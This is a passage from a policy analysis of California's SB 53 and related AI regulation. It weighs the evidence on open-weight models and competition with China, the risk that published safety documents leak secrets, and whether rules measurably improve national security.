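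Good evidence would be a case in which an American developer kept a model closed and cited a safety law as the reason. The 2024 statements could not include such a case because no American safety rule for frontier models was in force yet. The best-known restrictions on American models had other causes. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its abilities, and Meta kept a Llama model out of the EU mainly over data protection. SB 53 gives developers little reason to keep a model closed because it has no shutdown requirement. A company might still keep a model closed on its lawyers' advice without saying so, and public statements would not reveal those cases.

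CalChamber (2024) reported that Representative Zoe Lofgren feared SB 1047's treatment of open models would have a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness". Ion Stoica predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill was vetoed, and American developers of open models lost ground anyway. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and both of the leading open models that AISI singled out in 2026 were Chinese.

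If American companies stopped publishing open models, researchers could still study Chinese ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. But Americans would then depend more on models from a rival country. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI also warns that people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, which is equally true of American open models.

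Laws can't easily restrict access to open-weight models once they are public. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, CEPS reports, but anyone could still download the weights. This supports opponents of regulation, because a strict rule might stop American companies from publishing a dangerous model without stopping Chinese ones. The argument is stronger against rules that make open release impossible than against rules that require developers to describe their tests.

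### Published safety documents

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's transparency reports "could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities". The author then says that ChatGPT wrote most of that passage, but endorses its summary of the law. The column gives no example of a document that exposed either. It came out before SB 53 took effect, so it could not have cited a report published under the law.

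The warning would come true only if a developer published something sensitive that it would otherwise have kept private, and a competitor or attacker used it. SB 53 lets companies withhold such material. CSIS notes that they may publish redacted or summarised frameworks to protect sensitive commercial information. They may also remove details to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Safety incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public, so a leak from that office may be a bigger danger than the published documents.

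Much of the information SB 53 requires was already public, because OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards on their models' tests and risks before the law. The most sensitive new subject is probably how a company protects its models from theft, but the law does not require it to publish the technical details of its defences.

Companies have also lost secrets in other ways. Abiri cites a 2023 breach in which someone stole details of OpenAI's internal work, and the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model the same year. To blame SB 53 for a similar loss, investigators would have to trace it to a passage that the developer published because of the law, and R Street offers no such case.

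Some supporters of regulation think the documents will reveal too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Both complaints could be right if a report contained one damaging detail and little else of use. But companies choose the wording and can redact sensitive details, so vague documents seem the more likely problem.

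### Evidence that rules improve security

Supporters also have to show that rules make the country safer, and so far they have mostly offered forecasts. Abiri expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and misinformation first, then to put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually to produce AI systems that nobody controls. Some of the safeguards Abiri wants to keep, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, are not frontier safety rules. Abiri also cites a mathematical model in which strict regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is intense, but that model measures consumer welfare, not national security.

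Abiri writes that "only regulation can meaningfully suppress" the near-term dangers. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is a counterexample, since no law required it. There is still good reason to consider a rule, because a less careful company might have released the model and Anthropic could decide differently next time. But SB 53 may not change what a less careful company does, since the company could write itself an undemanding plan.

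The federal government's reaction to Mythos gives some support to the case for safety rules. CSIS reports that the Trump administration, which opposes state AI laws, briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June 2026 made this review voluntary. Officials who dislike regulation apparently thought testing could protect national security, though they were unwilling to require it.

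Better evidence would be a case in which a developer fixed a dangerous flaw because SB 53 required it to carry out or publish an assessment, or in which an incident report allowed officials to prevent further harm. The number of incidents in the state's annual summaries will not be enough, because developers might have found and fixed the same problems without the law.
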